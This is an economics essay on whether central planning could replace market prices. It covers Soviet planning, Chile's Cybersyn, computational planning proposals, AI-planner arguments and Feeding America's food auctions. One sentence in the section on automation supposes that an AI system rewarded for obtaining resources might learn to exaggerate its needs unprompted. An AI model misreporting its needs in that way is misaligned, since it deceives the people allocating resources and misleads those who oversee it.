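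Ownership matters mostly because of the incentives it creates. Mises argued that company directors ran their firms well because they held shares or hoped to, and that state managers would never have as much at stake. A bonus can partly imitate that stake, but not if the state always covers a factory's losses.

### Soviet planning

The Soviet planning committee, Gosplan, compared the expected supply of each major good with the expected need for it, rather than adopting Lange's scheme or Kantorovich's. *Optimizing things in the USSR* describes how planners calculated these balance sheets by hand. When steel was short, officials could raise the target for steel or cut somebody's allocation. But more steel required more coal, more coal required more machinery, and the machinery required more steel. Planners seldom had time to follow such chains very far.

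Soviet prices did little to direct inputs. Yuri Maltsev, a former economist at the Soviet Academy of Sciences, wrote in a 1990 foreword to Mises's essay that the government set 22 million prices and fixed each enterprise's planned profit as a percentage of its costs. At 10 per cent, a factory that spent 100 could earn 10 and one that spent 200 could earn 20, so a factory could increase its profit by wasting inputs. Maltsev firmly opposed socialism and gave no source for the number of prices.

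Targets created similar problems. *Book Review* (2014), a discussion of Francis Spufford's novel *Red Plenty*, notes that a manager judged by the number of products would rather make ten million bad ones than slightly fewer excellent ones. In the novel's account, allocation did even more harm, since a good factory could produce little without the right parts. Real factories hoarded materials and employed fixers, called *tolkachi*, to obtain supplies through favours and barter.

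Still, the Soviet economy produced steel, tanks and spacecraft for decades, so planning without market prices was not literally impossible. Soviet planners could also copy methods from market economies, as Mises had said state enterprises did. They generally did best when they had a few overriding goals, as in Neurath's wartime examples, and worst at supplying the enormous variety of consumer goods. By the late 1980s, according to official figures that Maltsev cites, 234 of 277 basic consumer goods were missing from state shops. This pattern fits the objections about computation, knowledge and incentives equally well, so we cannot infer from it which mattered most.

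In the early 1960s Viktor Glushkov, a computer scientist in Kyiv, proposed linking thousands of factories and offices to Moscow through regional computing centres. In *How Not to Network a Nation* (2016), the historian Benjamin Peters blames the failure of this project, later called OGAS, mainly on rivalry within the government. The finance ministry and the statistical administration fought over who would control it, and in 1970 the Politburo approved only a reduced version. Ministries went on to build separate systems that often could not exchange data. Managers who relied on hidden stocks also had little reason to want a national network.

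### Cybersyn in Chile

Chile tried planning on a much smaller scale. Salvador Allende's socialist government, elected in 1970, had taken over many large firms and was short of people to run them. In 1971 Fernando Flores, an official at the state development agency, asked the British management consultant Stafford Beer for help. Eden Medina describes the resulting project, Cybersyn, in *Cybernetic Revolutionaries* (2011).

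Factories reported a few figures to a mainframe computer in Santiago by telex, a system for sending typed messages over a wire. The figures included output, stocks of materials and the number of absent workers. A statistical program judged whether each change in them was likely to be random. If a change was unlikely to be random, the factory's own managers received a warning and had a limited time to deal with the problem before officials above them were told. Beer therefore left many decisions to people with local knowledge, as Hayek had recommended, but used these warnings instead of prices to inform them.

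Suppose a factory normally uses about 100 tonnes of coal a week. One week at 104 tonnes would not trigger an alarm, but several weeks at 115 would. Managers can see from the alarm that something has changed in their factory, but not whether the coal would be more useful in a power station. They could judge that from a price or a shadow price.

Cybersyn did not calculate shadow prices or allocate inputs among factories. Beer's team began building a simulator for testing economic policies, but the government never based any policy on it. The project's best-known feature, a futuristic operations room with seven swivel chairs and large wall screens, was a prototype that never came into regular use. Designers drew many of its displays by hand. According to Medina, by May 1973 the system covered about a quarter of the state's firms to some degree, and these firms earned about half of the state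 sector's revenue.

The telex network was most useful in October 1972, when truck owners went on strike against the government. Officials used it to find out where goods were running short, which roads were open and which trucks were still available, and then told drivers where to go. This non-price allocation helped the government survive the strike, although Allende also had to bring military officers into the cabinet. It was easier than planning an economy, since few people would dispute that food and fuel come first in such an emergency.

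Meanwhile, the government was holding down many prices and printing money to cover its deficits. Goods moved from the shops to the black market, and by the end of 1972 prices had more than doubled in a year. Strikes and a shortage of foreign credit made things worse. Cybersyn had no way to deal with these problems, and the military coup of September 1973 ended the project. Cybersyn had shown that simple technology could speed up reports from factories, but nobody in Chile had tried to replace prices with a computer.

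### Could a faster computer replace the market?

Lange had suggested a larger role for computers a few years earlier. In *The Computer and the Market* (1967), he wrote that the answer to Hayek was now to put the equations on a computer and solve them "in less than a second". He described the market as a computing device from before the electronic age that worked slowly, often overshot, and made some people richer and others poorer with every change in price.

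Lange still kept markets for consumer goods and for problems too large for any computer. He most wanted computers for long-term investment, because present prices do not show what things will be worth once new factories exist. Planners could calculate future shadow prices instead. The chip rents that misled buyers in 2025 are a good example of this weakness in present prices, but planners would also have had to forecast the demand for AI.

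Spain's electricity auction already uses a computer to match supply and demand. Its figures come from power companies and customers, who have a reason to be careful because their bids commit them to sell or pay. Lange's article explains how to solve the equations but not how to obtain equally good figures.

By the 1990s, computers were millions of times faster than any that Lange's generation had started with. Cottrell and Cockshott (1993), in *Calculation, Complexity And Planning*, argued that planning a whole economy had become feasible. They proposed to calculate the labour needed for each product, including the labour in its inputs. If product *i* takes λ*ᵢ* hours of direct labour and *aᵢⱼ* units of each input *j*, its labour content is

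*vᵢ* = λ*ᵢ* + *aᵢ*₁*v*₁ + *aᵢ*₂*v*₂ + … + *aᵢₙvₙ*

Solving 10 million such equations the standard way would have taken a mid-1980s supercomputer about 1.5 million years. But a product has perhaps 100 direct inputs, so nearly all the *a*s are zero and the computer can skip them. It can also start with a rough answer and improve it in about 20 rounds. That takes 10 million × 100 × 20 = 20 billion steps. At 10 instructions per step and 200 million instructions per second, the calculation takes about 17 minutes. The same method can work out how much of everything a plan requires.

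This convincingly answers the objection that a plan with millions of products is too complicated to balance. The first Soviet model of this kind, in 1960, had only 157 products, and Cottrell and Cockshott argue that the Soviet Union attempted central planning before it had the computers for it. But balancing a plan is easier than finding the best one. In the problem with goods A and B, their calculation would show that making 20 of each takes 60 units of each input, but not that the best plan makes 30 of each.

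Cottrell and Cockshott would pay people in certificates for hours worked and let shops adjust prices until supply matched demand. Planners would then make more of any good whose price exceeded its labour content. This fails in a fully automated economy, where every good has a labour content of zero. Planners could count another input instead, but Mises's objection to counting only labour applies to any single input. If they counted only power, they would prefer A, which yields 4 per unit of power, to B, which yields 2.50. But switching entirely to A would reduce the total from 270 to 180.

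Cottrell and Cockshott recognise that labour time leaves out some natural scarcity. They suggest charging industries for research into substitutes for exhaustible materials, and leaving some environmental choices to democratic debate. They also think a network of personal computers could collect the data. Such a network would deliver figures quickly but would not by itself give managers a reason to report them honestly.

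### Shalizi's objections

Shalizi's essay does not mention Cottrell and Cockshott, but it addresses the harder problem of finding the best plan. With *n* quantities to choose, *m* limits to respect and an allowed error of ε, the best methods that Shalizi describes are guaranteed to finish in a number of steps proportional to

(*m* + *n*)^(3/2) × *n*² × log(1/ε)

If *n* and *m* both grow a thousandfold, the number of steps grows about 30-billion-fold. Shalizi generously allows one second to plan the 12 million products that the Soviet Union made in 1983. But a coat in Smolensk is no use to somebody in Moscow, so the plan has to treat coats in the two cities as different goods. With a thousand locations, the planner has to choose 12 billion quantities, and the calculation takes about a thousand years.

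That figure comes from a worst-case bound, so it may be far too pessimistic for a real economy, where most products are not directly connected. If the time grew only in proportion to *n*^(3/2), the same plan would take about nine hours. Computers also keep getting faster. Shalizi's other objections are stronger because they do not depend on the size of the plan.

One of them concerns fixed costs. Linear programming assumes that the first unit of a good takes the same inputs as the ten-thousandth, but a flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk needs a crew and an aircraft even if it carries one passenger. Suppose that starting production of good B takes 30 units of power, however many units are made. The best plan is now 40 of A and 10 of B, worth 210, compared with 180 if the office makes only A. A unit of compute is still worth 1 and a unit of power 2, so each unit of B is worth only as much as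 the inputs used to make it, which leaves nothing to cover the start-up power, worth 60. A manager with orders to cover all costs would stop making B, and the value of output would fall from 210 to 180.

Planners also face the toll bridge problem. They cannot use shadow prices to decide whether to start a production line, so they have to compare whole plans with and without it. For 50 such lines there are more than a quadrillion combinations. Good software can often rule out most of them without checking each one, but no known method does so reliably for every problem. Shalizi points out that markets have trouble with fixed costs too. The difficulty would probably matter more after automation, when fixed costs make up a larger share of total costs.

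Shalizi also asks who would choose the plan's goals. Nobody has considered preferences about 12 million products in a thousand places. Voters could choose between summaries of several plans, as Neurath wanted, but officials would then fill in the details, which also involve choices about whose wants matter. A firm can plan internally because profit gives it a definite goal, but a whole economy has no such figure to maximise, because profit is a claim on what other people produce.

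Markets settle the matter by giving more weight to people with more money, which Shalizi finds repugnant when incomes are very unequal. He therefore sees a fairly equal distribution of income as a complement to markets. Whether modern AI could better discover what people want is a newer question, but even a plan that everyone had voted for would disappoint some people once they had to live with it. Markets give producers constant feedback through what people buy and what they leave on the shelf, and Shalizi knows of no other system that does this as well. In the planning problem, a planner who had valued good A at 12 would learn from unsold stock that people would pay only 4.

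## AI as economic planner: what it changes in the case for prices

Hayek argued that no planner could gather everything that people on the spot know. In *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue that AI weakens this objection to central planning because it can record such knowledge and pass it on. Their model of a headquarters and two local managers shows how this could shift control towards the centre.

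### Two cafés and a headquarters

Suppose Rosa and Karl each manage a café in the same chain, and either the headquarters owns both cafés or each manager owns their own. All three put in effort that no contract can fully specify, such as Rosa's effort to learn what her neighbourhood likes to eat. They bargain over the income afterwards, and what each can demand depends on how well they would do without the others. Ownership therefore affects how much effort they put in.

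The model divides the income using the Shapley value, a standard rule for sharing what a group earns together. Rosa, Karl and the headquarters join the business in a random order, and each receives what they add on joining. Rosa joins last in two of the six possible orders, and in one she joins after the headquarters but before Karl. In the other three she joins before the headquarters and has to work alone, because in the model the managers cannot team up without it.

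Suppose extra effort by Rosa would add 60 to what she and the headquarters can earn from her café, but only 12 to what she could earn alone. If she owns the café, these two cases are worth 60/6 + 12/2 = 16 to her. If the headquarters owns both cafés, Rosa has nothing to run alone, but she and the headquarters can coordinate the two cafés. If coordination doubles the value of her effort to 120, she receives 120/6 = 20. She gets the same from the case in which all three work together under either ownership, so she has more reason to make the effort when the headquarters owns both cafés.

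In general, let λ be the factor by which coordination multiplies the value of a manager's effort, and α the fraction of that value (before coordination) that the manager could get alone. Central ownership gives managers more reason to work if λ/6 > 1/6 + α/2, which simplifies to

λ > 1 + 3α

In the example α is 0.2, so λ has to exceed 1.6. The headquarters always has at least as much reason to work when it owns both cafés, so this condition is enough to make central ownership better. Central ownership can also be better when the condition fails, if the headquarters' effort matters much more than the managers'.

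Now suppose that the headquarters can no longer run Karl's café without him, because only Karl knows how. When Rosa and the headquarters bargain without him, his café is useless to them, so there is nothing to coordinate. Rosa's effort then earns her 60/6 = 10 if the headquarters owns the cafés and 16 if she owns hers. The headquarters has the same reason to work either way, so local ownership is better however large λ is. This is Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's version of Hayek's argument.

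If AI can use sales records and transcripts of Karl's work to learn what he knows, headquarters keeps that knowledge even if he leaves. The comparison is then 20 against 16 again, so central ownership is better.

AI can also help a headquarters keep track of more cafés. For *N* cafés, of which the headquarters can handle only *K*, the condition becomes

λ > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1))

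With 100 cafés and α still at 0.2, λ must exceed about 12 if the headquarters can handle 10 cafés, but only 1.2 if it can handle all 100.

### Does AI move control to the centre?

Retailing offers some support for the model. In the 1980s the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies used software to tell each shop when to mix dough, bake and hand out free samples. Walmart linked its stores to its head office by satellite from 1987, and central managers decided what each store would stock. Between 1977 and 2007, the share of American retail sales made by single-shop businesses fell from about half to a third. But this happened before modern AI, and chains have other advantages, such as the lower prices they can demand from suppliers.

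In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, Goldfarb replies that AI can also move knowledge from headquarters to local owners. A franchise already puts much of what its cafés should do in a manual, but marketing and supply-management skills often stay at headquarters. If AI gives every café owner those skills, Rosa may no longer need the chain. This would raise α in the model. If she could get 80 per cent of the value of her effort on her own, instead of 20 per cent, λ would have to exceed 3.4 instead of 1.6. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that AI can have this effect, but expect the gains from coordination to matter more. Goldfarb thinks they give no specific reason why only large organisations would have access to powerful AI, and notes that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months.

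Even if AI does favour headquarters, the model is about control within firms and industries. Walmart rents land, buys fuel and hires staff at market prices, and its profits show whether its internal planning is worth the cost. The model takes the value of a café's output as given to work out who should own the café, and does not explain how anyone would know that value if nobody bought or sold anything. This gap is a good reason for Goldfarb's "quibbles" with drawing conclusions about Hayek and socialism from the model.

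### Knowledge that markets create

Some people expect AI to plan whole economies. Jack Ma, founder of the Chinese company Alibaba, predicted that big data would let planners find the market's "invisible hand", according to Conversable Economist's *Will AI Make a Planned Economy Feasible* (2023). Megger (2025), in *Central Planning, Computing Technology, and Economic Problems*, describes more detailed proposals from recent socialist writers, in which a computer would keep an up-to-date table of what each industry uses, machine learning would predict demand, and voters would choose which combination of goods to make.

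Boettke and Candela (2023), in *On the feasibility of technosocialism*, object that these proposals treat the knowledge a planner needs as data that already exist, when it "only emerges through the exchange of property rights". Suppose a baker and a gym owner both want to rent the same empty shop, and neither has worked out what it is worth to them. The baker does so only after the gym owner offers 3,000 a month, by checking how many people walk past and whether a cheaper street would do. If an official had assigned the shop, nobody would have made that calculation, so there would be no figure for a computer to collect.

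Megger makes a similar argument about consumers, whose preferences are often vague until they have to choose. He accepts that AI may predict many purchases accurately from online data, but argues that it can't anticipate every invention or unexpected event. He also accepts that Mises put too much weight on the lack of a common unit, because a computer can compare plans without one, and he sees adapting to change as the real problem.

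Boettke and Candela are right that some knowledge appears only when people make real choices, but this may not require private ownership. A state could let people spend equal incomes in its shops, as Lange proposed for consumer goods, and could let state enterprises bid for premises. Megger, like Mises, objects that state managers would not be risking their own money. This objection is serious when the managers are people. But an AI manager has no savings at stake under either private or state ownership, so what matters is whether anyone both loses money when it bids badly and can replace it.

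Megger also cites Martinelli (2024), who argues in *An Agent-Based Approach to the Limits of Economic Planning* that computers can pursue goals but cannot create new ones as entrepreneurs do. This argument is weaker, since a planner could have an AI system propose new products and test the most promising in a few towns. A greater danger is that the same planner would have to approve every proposal.

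Suppose that any one investor has a 20 per cent chance of recognising the value of a good idea. If ten investors judge it independently, the chance that at least one will fund it is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89 per cent. A single planner with the same judgement has a 20 per cent chance. The planner could set up ten independent panels and fund whatever any of them liked, but it would then also fund more bad ideas, as the investors do. The market would lose its advantage if all ten investors relied on the same AI model and it gave them the same answer.

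The economist Daron Acemoglu raised a similar worry about markets in a 2023 Project Syndicate article. A few large companies lead the development of AI, and much of humanity could end up getting its information from one model. Acemoglu concludes that keeping decisions decentralised may now require more regulation, although people have often used Hayek's arguments to oppose regulation.

Dapprich and Greenwood take a more favourable view of planning in *Cybersocialism and the Socialist Calculation Debate*. They reject the claim that advances in computing make no difference, and argue that these advances have already changed the debate.

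### Who would choose the goals?

Gmeiner and Harper, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Calculation*, concede more to planning than Boettke and Candela do. They think AI's potential "seriously undermines" the arguments of Mises and Hayek, because computers can now collect and process much more of the information that planners lacked. But they conclude that AI planning would do worse than a market, largely because data are unreliable and goals are hard to set.

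One of their examples is a cancer drug that costs hundreds of thousands of dollars and extends a dying patient's life by two or three months. A planner whose goal is to preserve life will supply the drug, while one whose goal is to get the most health from the resources used will treat patients with better prospects instead. Politicians would have to settle a huge number of such questions in advance, and the programmers who turned their answers into code would inevitably settle some themselves. Elected officials would then be responsible for decisions they might not understand or control.

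Gmeiner and Harper say that a market finds the "highest and best use" of resources by giving them to whoever values them most, but a market would ration a cancer drug partly by ability to pay. A planner's goals at least have to be written down, so voters could in principle object to them.

Gmeiner and Harper's point about mistakes is stronger. They accept that markets make mistakes, since about 40 per cent of new consumer products fail and only half of the American firms founded in 2012 survived for five years. But a firm that keeps losing money eventually has to close, even if its managers still believe in it. An AI planner would need an equally reliable way to end its failed projects. It might also treat an unauthorised new business as a departure from the plan and shut it down. China partly avoided this problem by letting firms produce for the open market once they had met the state's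 targets, but that leaves part of the economy unplanned.

Acemoglu is more concerned about what a planner would do with good information. In the early 1930s, a famine killed about five million Ukrainians. Acemoglu argues that Stalin had enough information and deliberately used it to take as much grain from the region as possible. Better computers would not have prevented the famine, and might have helped officials find the remaining grain.

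### A simulated contest between a planner and a market

Fernández Salguero (2026), in *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning*, compared a planner with two kinds of market in the same simulated economies. Each economy has 150 sectors, 140 firms, ten regions and seven groups of people with different needs.

The planner is a fixed set of formulas rather than a modern AI model. It estimates demand for each good with an average error of about 3 per cent, calculates how much of each good the economy must make, including goods used to make other goods, and then gives priority to essentials. In the ordinary market, firms produce more when they expect higher margins, and prices respond to shortages over ten rounds. A "meta-market" has larger reserves and steadier prices.

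A separate program scores each system on eleven kinds of loss, including unmet demand, inequality, poor quality, corruption and environmental harm, with lower scores being better. People disagree about how much each kind matters, so the program averages the results over many random sets of weights.

| Simulated economies | Planner | Market | Meta-market |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 10 | 0.102 | 0.307 | 0.268 |
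| 5 more, with larger disruptions | 0.110 | 0.313 | 0.270 |
| 100 more, with the widest range of disruptions | 0.133 | 0.333 | 0.287 |

The planner won in all 115 cases. In a simulated fuel shortage, it left 8 per cent of demand for essential goods unmet, compared with 78 per cent for the market. Fernández Salguero also used a program to search for disruptions that would make the planner do worse than the meta-market. It found none, though it made only 18 attempts for each type of economy. In the closest result, the planner's loss was 0.237 and the meta-market's was 0.318.

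These margins are too large to be luck, but Fernández Salguero acknowledges that the design favours the planner. The most serious fault is that the program assigns firms to sectors at random and keeps them there. In the economy he checked, 61 of the 150 sectors (41 per cent) had no firms. The ordinary market supplies a reserve equal to 10 per cent of demand in every sector, plus some informal production. Without the informal production, an average of 37 per cent of demand would go unmet even if every sector with firms met its demand in full.

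In a real market, a good that nobody made would command a high price, and firms would start to make it. The simulated price also rises, but no firm can enter the sector in response. The test therefore leaves out one of the main things a price signal is supposed to do.

Only the planner uses the network that shows which goods go into making others. Firms in the market can produce without buying inputs, which makes their task easier in one way, but they also can't respond to other firms' demand for inputs. The scoring is also wrong because it compares total output with consumer demand alone. If consumers want 100 tonnes of steel, factories need another 50, and the planner produces only 120, the economy is 30 tonnes short, but the scoring program reports no shortage.

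The program also fixes the planner's rights violations at zero, so the planner could never lose points for spying on people or seizing their property. Rights violations are one of two kinds of loss that the scoring tends to weight more heavily.

A separate test of misreporting has a similar problem. The program simulates 1,500 participants who exaggerate their needs by 15 to 140 per cent, and on average they end up worse off for doing so. But it penalises them by comparing their claims with independent estimates of what they really need, and a planner that had such estimates would have little reason to ask people for their needs.

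The benchmark shows that the calculations take little computing time, since the whole set of original tests took about seven seconds, but it is very weak evidence that planning would beat a real market. A fair test would at least have to let firms enter new sectors and make both systems obtain their inputs from the same network. It would also need new products for either system to discover, and this benchmark has none.

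### Is economic calculation undecidable?

Some critics of planning hope to prove by logic alone that it is impossible. *The Incompleteness of Central Planning* (2024) uses Kurt Gödel's theorems about the limits of formal systems to argue that planning would be impossible even without practical difficulties. Komendarczyk, Block and colleagues (2026) are working towards a more precise result in *A Formalization of Austrian Economics*.

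The paper translates Mises's account of human action into formal logic and derives several of his propositions, such as the law of diminishing marginal utility. It also uses the proof-checking language Lean to confirm that its basic axioms are consistent, by constructing an example in which Robinson Crusoe satisfies all of them. However, it only sketches the argument that economic calculation is undecidable and leaves the proof to future work.

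A yes-or-no problem is undecidable if no single computer program can answer every case correctly. In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing showed that it is undecidable whether a given program will ever stop running. Komendarczyk and colleagues say that, once they add production to their system, it will contain a corresponding economy for each possible program.

A bakery could be set up to release its bread only when its control program stops. To know whether everyone can have bread, a planner would then have to know whether the program will ever stop. A planning program that could answer such questions for every economy could therefore solve Turing's halting problem, which no program can do.

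If the full proof works, it will show that no program can tell, for every economy the axioms allow, whether a target is achievable. That would not rule out AI planning a particular economy well. Real plans have deadlines. If the bread has to arrive within a thousand steps, the planner can run the control program for a thousand steps and check whether it arrives. The planner can also choose the best plan it finds without knowing whether a better one exists.

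The result would not favour markets either. If firms and traders were AI systems, they would be programs too, and no combination of them could answer a question that no program can answer. Komendarczyk and colleagues do not present the result as replacing Mises's or Hayek's arguments.

They also sketch a proof that their language cannot express which allocation is best for society without prices. Their system only ranks each person's own goals. If two people have identical circumstances and rankings, the system has no way to determine which of them should get the last loaf. A price would settle this, but only by giving the loaf to whoever could pay more.

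### What automation itself changes

Planning would be easier for AI if AI also did most of the work. A factory manager may exaggerate how much compute a good needs in order to protect a bonus. In an automated factory, logs could record exactly how much each unit used, and the machines would have no such incentive to exaggerate unless somebody gave them one. Far fewer workers would also have unique skills, because a company or a state could copy what one machine had learned to all the others.

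Logs record only what a machine has already done. They wouldn't show that a factory could manage with less compute in a cooler building unless somebody had thought to try it. But AI systems could run a great many such experiments, so Hayek's objection is probably much weaker for the production of familiar goods.

Misreporting could return through the people who control the machines. If local officials benefited from a larger allocation of compute, they could run a factory wastefully so that its accurate logs showed it needed more. Gmeiner and Harper expect people to deceive an AI planner in such ways, just as some motorists put mannequins in their cars to use carpool lanes. An AI system rewarded for obtaining resources might also learn to exaggerate its needs without anyone telling it to.

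Automation does much less to reveal what people want. A personal AI assistant might know its owner's tastes very well, but it would have a reason to exaggerate them if the owner gave up nothing by claiming more. Suppose two people want the last house by the sea. It is worth 9 to one and 7 to the other, measured by what each would give up for it. If the planner gives the house to whoever claims to want it more, both assistants will claim the highest number allowed.

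Economists have found ways to encourage honest claims. In this case, the planner could give the house to the person with the higher claim and charge that person the amount of the other's claim. The first person would pay 7 for the house and would gain nothing by claiming more than 9. The second would gain nothing by exaggerating either, since outbidding the first would mean paying 9 for a house worth 7 to them. But the winner now pays a price, and the claims depend on purchasing power as well as need. Boettke and Candela, in *Problem with Technosocialism*, quote Cockshott and Cottrell, who favour planning, as agreeing that it must be in people's interest "to supply accurate information".

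A state could use AI to calculate shadow prices for land, energy and compute from machine data, while people still paid for what they consumed out of a limited income. This is close to Lange's scheme of 1936, and automation would make it much more practical than it was then. The state would decide how much income each person received, so purchasing power would not have to depend on wages or inherited property. It would still need a way for people with unusual ideas to obtain land and compute after its AI had rejected their requests.

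## American food banks: bidding with points instead of money

Feeding America, a charity that passes donated food to more than 200 regional food banks, already separates purchasing power from wealth in roughly this way. It gives each food bank an amount of internal currency in proportion to the need in its area, and the food banks use this currency to bid against each other for truckloads of food.

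The food banks pay only to transport and store the food, but it is a rival good, so somebody still has to decide which food bank gets each truckload.

### The queue before 2005

In *How Food Banks Use Markets to Feed the Poor* (2017), the economist Canice Prendergast describes the system that he helped to replace with auctions. Feeding America measured each area's need by a "Goal Factor", based mainly on how many poor people lived there. The food bank that had received the least food relative to its need was first in the queue, and had four to six hours to accept or refuse a truckload. If it refused, the load still counted as food it had received, because donors wanted their warehouses cleared quickly.

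The system distributed food almost exactly in proportion to need, as its designers intended. A food bank with 1 per cent more need received 1.01 per cent more food. But Feeding America supplied only about a quarter of the food banks' food and did not know what else they had. It offered potatoes to the Idaho food bank, which already had a warehouse full of them. In this very simple case of Hayek's knowledge problem, the calculation was easy and the planner had no reason to cheat, but it lacked information that the food banks had.

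Charging food banks money would have shown what they wanted, but their budgets would then have depended on fundraising, which may be hardest in the poorest areas. Many food bank directors also distrusted markets. One member of the design group told Prendergast, "I am a socialist. That's why I run a food bank." He later became one of the new system's most enthusiastic users.

### How the shares work

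In July 2005 each food bank received a stock of "shares" in proportion to its Goal Factor. Food banks can use shares only for items offered within the system and cannot exchange them for dollars. Twice each weekday, they submit sealed bids for truckloads, and the highest bidder gives up the shares it bid. At midnight Feeding America returns all the shares spent that day to the food banks, again in proportion to need.

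Suppose there are only three food banks, and they spend 10,000 shares in a day.

| Food bank | Share of total need | Shares spent | Shares received at midnight | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 2,000 | 5,000 | +3,000 |
| B | 30% | 0 | 3,000 | +3,000 |
| C | 20% | 8,000 | 2,000 | −6,000 |

Food bank C can now bid less for tomorrow's food, and the others can bid more. C therefore had to consider whether its load was worth 8,000 shares, although nobody paid money for the food. When the supply of food grows by 5 per cent, Feeding America issues 5 per cent more shares, so past winning bids remain a useful guide to future ones.

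Food banks can bid as little as −2,000 shares. If one takes a load of fizzy drinks at −1,000, it receives 1,000 shares for collecting and storing them, and 1,000 fewer are returned to all food banks at midnight. Donors may stop offering food if nobody accepts it, so it can be worth giving shares to a food bank that takes an unwanted load, much as some Spanish power plants pay buyers to take electricity to avoid a shutdown. Altmann's *Choice by Design* examines nearly 27,000 auctions between 2014 and 2017 and finds that 34 per cent of loads sold for zero or less.

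A food bank with too much yogurt can also sell it to the others for shares. Prendergast (2016) explains in *The Allocation of Food to Food Banks* that Feeding America taxed these sales at 10 per cent, reasoning that a food bank with food to sell probably had more than enough. The designers had considered giving smaller budgets to food banks near large food companies, but there were too many exceptions for a formula to be fair.

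### What the bids revealed

Between 2005 and 2011, a pound of cereal sold for as many shares as 49 pounds of fresh produce. Prendergast's other estimates range from 35 to 143 pounds, depending on the data and method, but all are far above the one pound implied by the old rule, which counted every pound of food equally.

Food banks bid little for vegetables because they already had so many from local donors that another truckload added very little. Cereal drew higher bids because it keeps for months and almost everyone eats it. Low prices may also reflect weak competition. A food bank in Tennessee can win a nearby load of produce with a tiny bid if distant food banks expect similar loads closer to home.

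Once they could bid, food banks with generous local donors tended to buy smaller amounts of expensive food, while those with few donors bought cheap food in bulk. Over several years, a quarter of food banks received less than half as many pounds of food as under the queue, and another quarter received at least twice as many. Some well-supplied food banks left many of their shares unspent, which lowered prices for everyone else. Prendergast estimates that, as a result, the group buying mostly cheap food received 66 per cent more of it than before, and 10 per cent more expensive food.

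Under the auctions, a food bank with 10 per cent more need received only 4.3 per cent more pounds of food. By weight alone, the auctions seem to target need less well than the old formula did, but larger food banks had chosen better food or saved their shares, partly because they had more food from other sources. The old formula closely followed a measure of need that left out those sources.

### Effects on supply and waste

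*The Allocation of Food to Food Banks* (Prendergast, 2022), the final version of the earlier study, estimates that this reallocation raised the value of the food by 21 per cent, or $115 million a year. Food banks also collected food from closer by, which saved another $16 million.

The dollar figure is less certain than the percentage, because shares have no official exchange rate. Chicago Booth's *Market Forces Can Help Fill Food Banks*, an essay by Prendergast, explains how to infer a rate from driving distance. An extra mile of driving costs about 80 cents, so if food banks bid 0.16 shares less for a load a mile further away, a share is worth about $5. Prendergast's data gave roughly that figure. Altmann, who could also see the losing bids, estimated that an extra mile was worth 39 shares on average, which would make a share worth about 2 cents.

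Altmann avoids the problem by measuring the benefit in food. His simulations suggest that replacing the queue was worth as much as an extra 105 tons a day, in a system that handles about 320. The queue would have placed 227 tons a day, while the auctions place 300. The gain is a model's estimate, not a record of what spoiled, but Prendergast also found a large gain using separate data and a different method.

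The gain came partly from changes other than prices. The queue offered loads one at a time, each to at most about ten food banks. Altmann attributes 16 per cent of the gain to offering each load to everyone, 36 per cent to letting food banks show how much they want it, and 48 per cent to offering many loads at once. The margins of error are wide, and he could not simulate a system that offered many loads at once without bids. So it is unclear how much of the benefit another charity could get from a shared list without a currency.

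Donations rose by more than 100 million pounds a year around the time of the change, from a base of a little over 200 million. It is unclear how much of this increase the auctions caused. They let Feeding America accept loads it would once have struggled to place, and donors usually had their food collected within 12 hours instead of waiting up to three days. Food banks' sales of their own surplus added about 12 million pounds a year. But Hurricane Katrina struck two months after the launch and may have prompted donations that would have come under any system.

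### Protecting small food banks

The designers worried that large food banks would assign someone to watch the auctions and outbid the others at the last moment. Sealed bids prevent this, and every load must appear on the website at least two hours before bidding closes. Small food banks can bid jointly for a truckload and split it. They can also borrow shares without interest, but at least half of their later allocations must go towards repaying the loan.

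Food banks used credit in about 11 per cent of winning bids from 2008 to 2011, although only half of them were eligible for it. They mostly used it for expensive items. Other safeguards proved unnecessary. Food banks could ask Feeding America's staff to bid for them, but did so only when a director was on holiday. A committee could raise a food bank's budget by up to half, but it never met in the years Prendergast studied because nobody applied.

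Large food banks can still outbid smaller ones for a particular load. Marketplace's *How Feeding America's "Choice System" facilitates equitable food distribution* (2025) follows a Missouri food bank during a shortage of baby formula. The food bank won a truckload of snacks for 3,000 shares, but the formula went to a New York food bank for 40,000, more than Missouri had. New York has more poor families and therefore more shares, so it can outbid Missouri even if babies in both places need the formula equally. This matters much more in a week when only one truckload is available than over many auctions, because the shares New York spends go back to all the food banks.

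### When a lottery beats a sale

Feeding America could set budgets according to need. An organiser who cannot do that may have to choose between selling a scarce good for money and rationing it.

Suppose a poor person and a rich person want the same item. The poor person would gain 10 from it but can offer only 2, because each unit of money is worth five times as much to them as to the rich person. The rich person would gain 6 and can offer 6.

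| Method | Who gets the item | Gain from the item |
|---|---|---|
| Sale | The rich person | 6 |
| Lottery | Either, with equal chances | 8 on average |
| Sale if both had equal wealth | The poor person | 10 |

The lottery does better than the sale because the person willing to pay more is the one who would benefit less. If the two had equal wealth, they would offer 10 and 6, and the sale would do better than the lottery.

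In 1977 the economist Martin Weitzman, in *Is the price system or rationing more effective in getting a commodity*, derived a general condition for a good that can be divided. He compared selling it with giving everyone the same ration. The ideal, in his model, is what people would buy if all had the same income, and each method's error is the average squared difference from that ideal. The advantage of selling is then

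δ = V(ε) − *B*²*p*²V(λ)

Here ε is how far above or below average a person's purchases would be if incomes were equal, and λ is how much an extra dollar is worth to that person. *p* is the market price, *B* is how strongly purchases respond to it, and V is variance. The first part of the formula is the error from ignoring differences in need, and the second is the error from letting income affect who gets what.

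Suppose half of the people need 12 kilograms of some food and half need 8. Giving everyone 10 kilograms misses each person's need by 2, so the squared error is 4. If the food is sold instead, and income makes poor people buy 3 kilograms less than they need and rich people 3 more, the squared error is 9, and rationing is better. If income shifts purchases by only 1 kilogram, the squared error is 1, and selling is better. A higher price also favors rationing, because income then affects purchases more.

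Weitzman left out what happens to the money from the sale, but warned that this might be the most important question of all. In the two-person example, the rich person needs to pay only a little over 2 to win. If the organiser gives that 2 to the poor person, the poor person gains 10 and the rich person still gains 4 after paying, for a total of 14, which is far better than the lottery.

Letting people resell what they win has a similar effect. If the poor person won the lottery, they could sell the item to the rich person for 4, so the rich person would end up with it whoever won. Weitzman accepted that resale leaves both people better off, but pointed out that this matters little to someone who cares about who gets the medicine or the housing.

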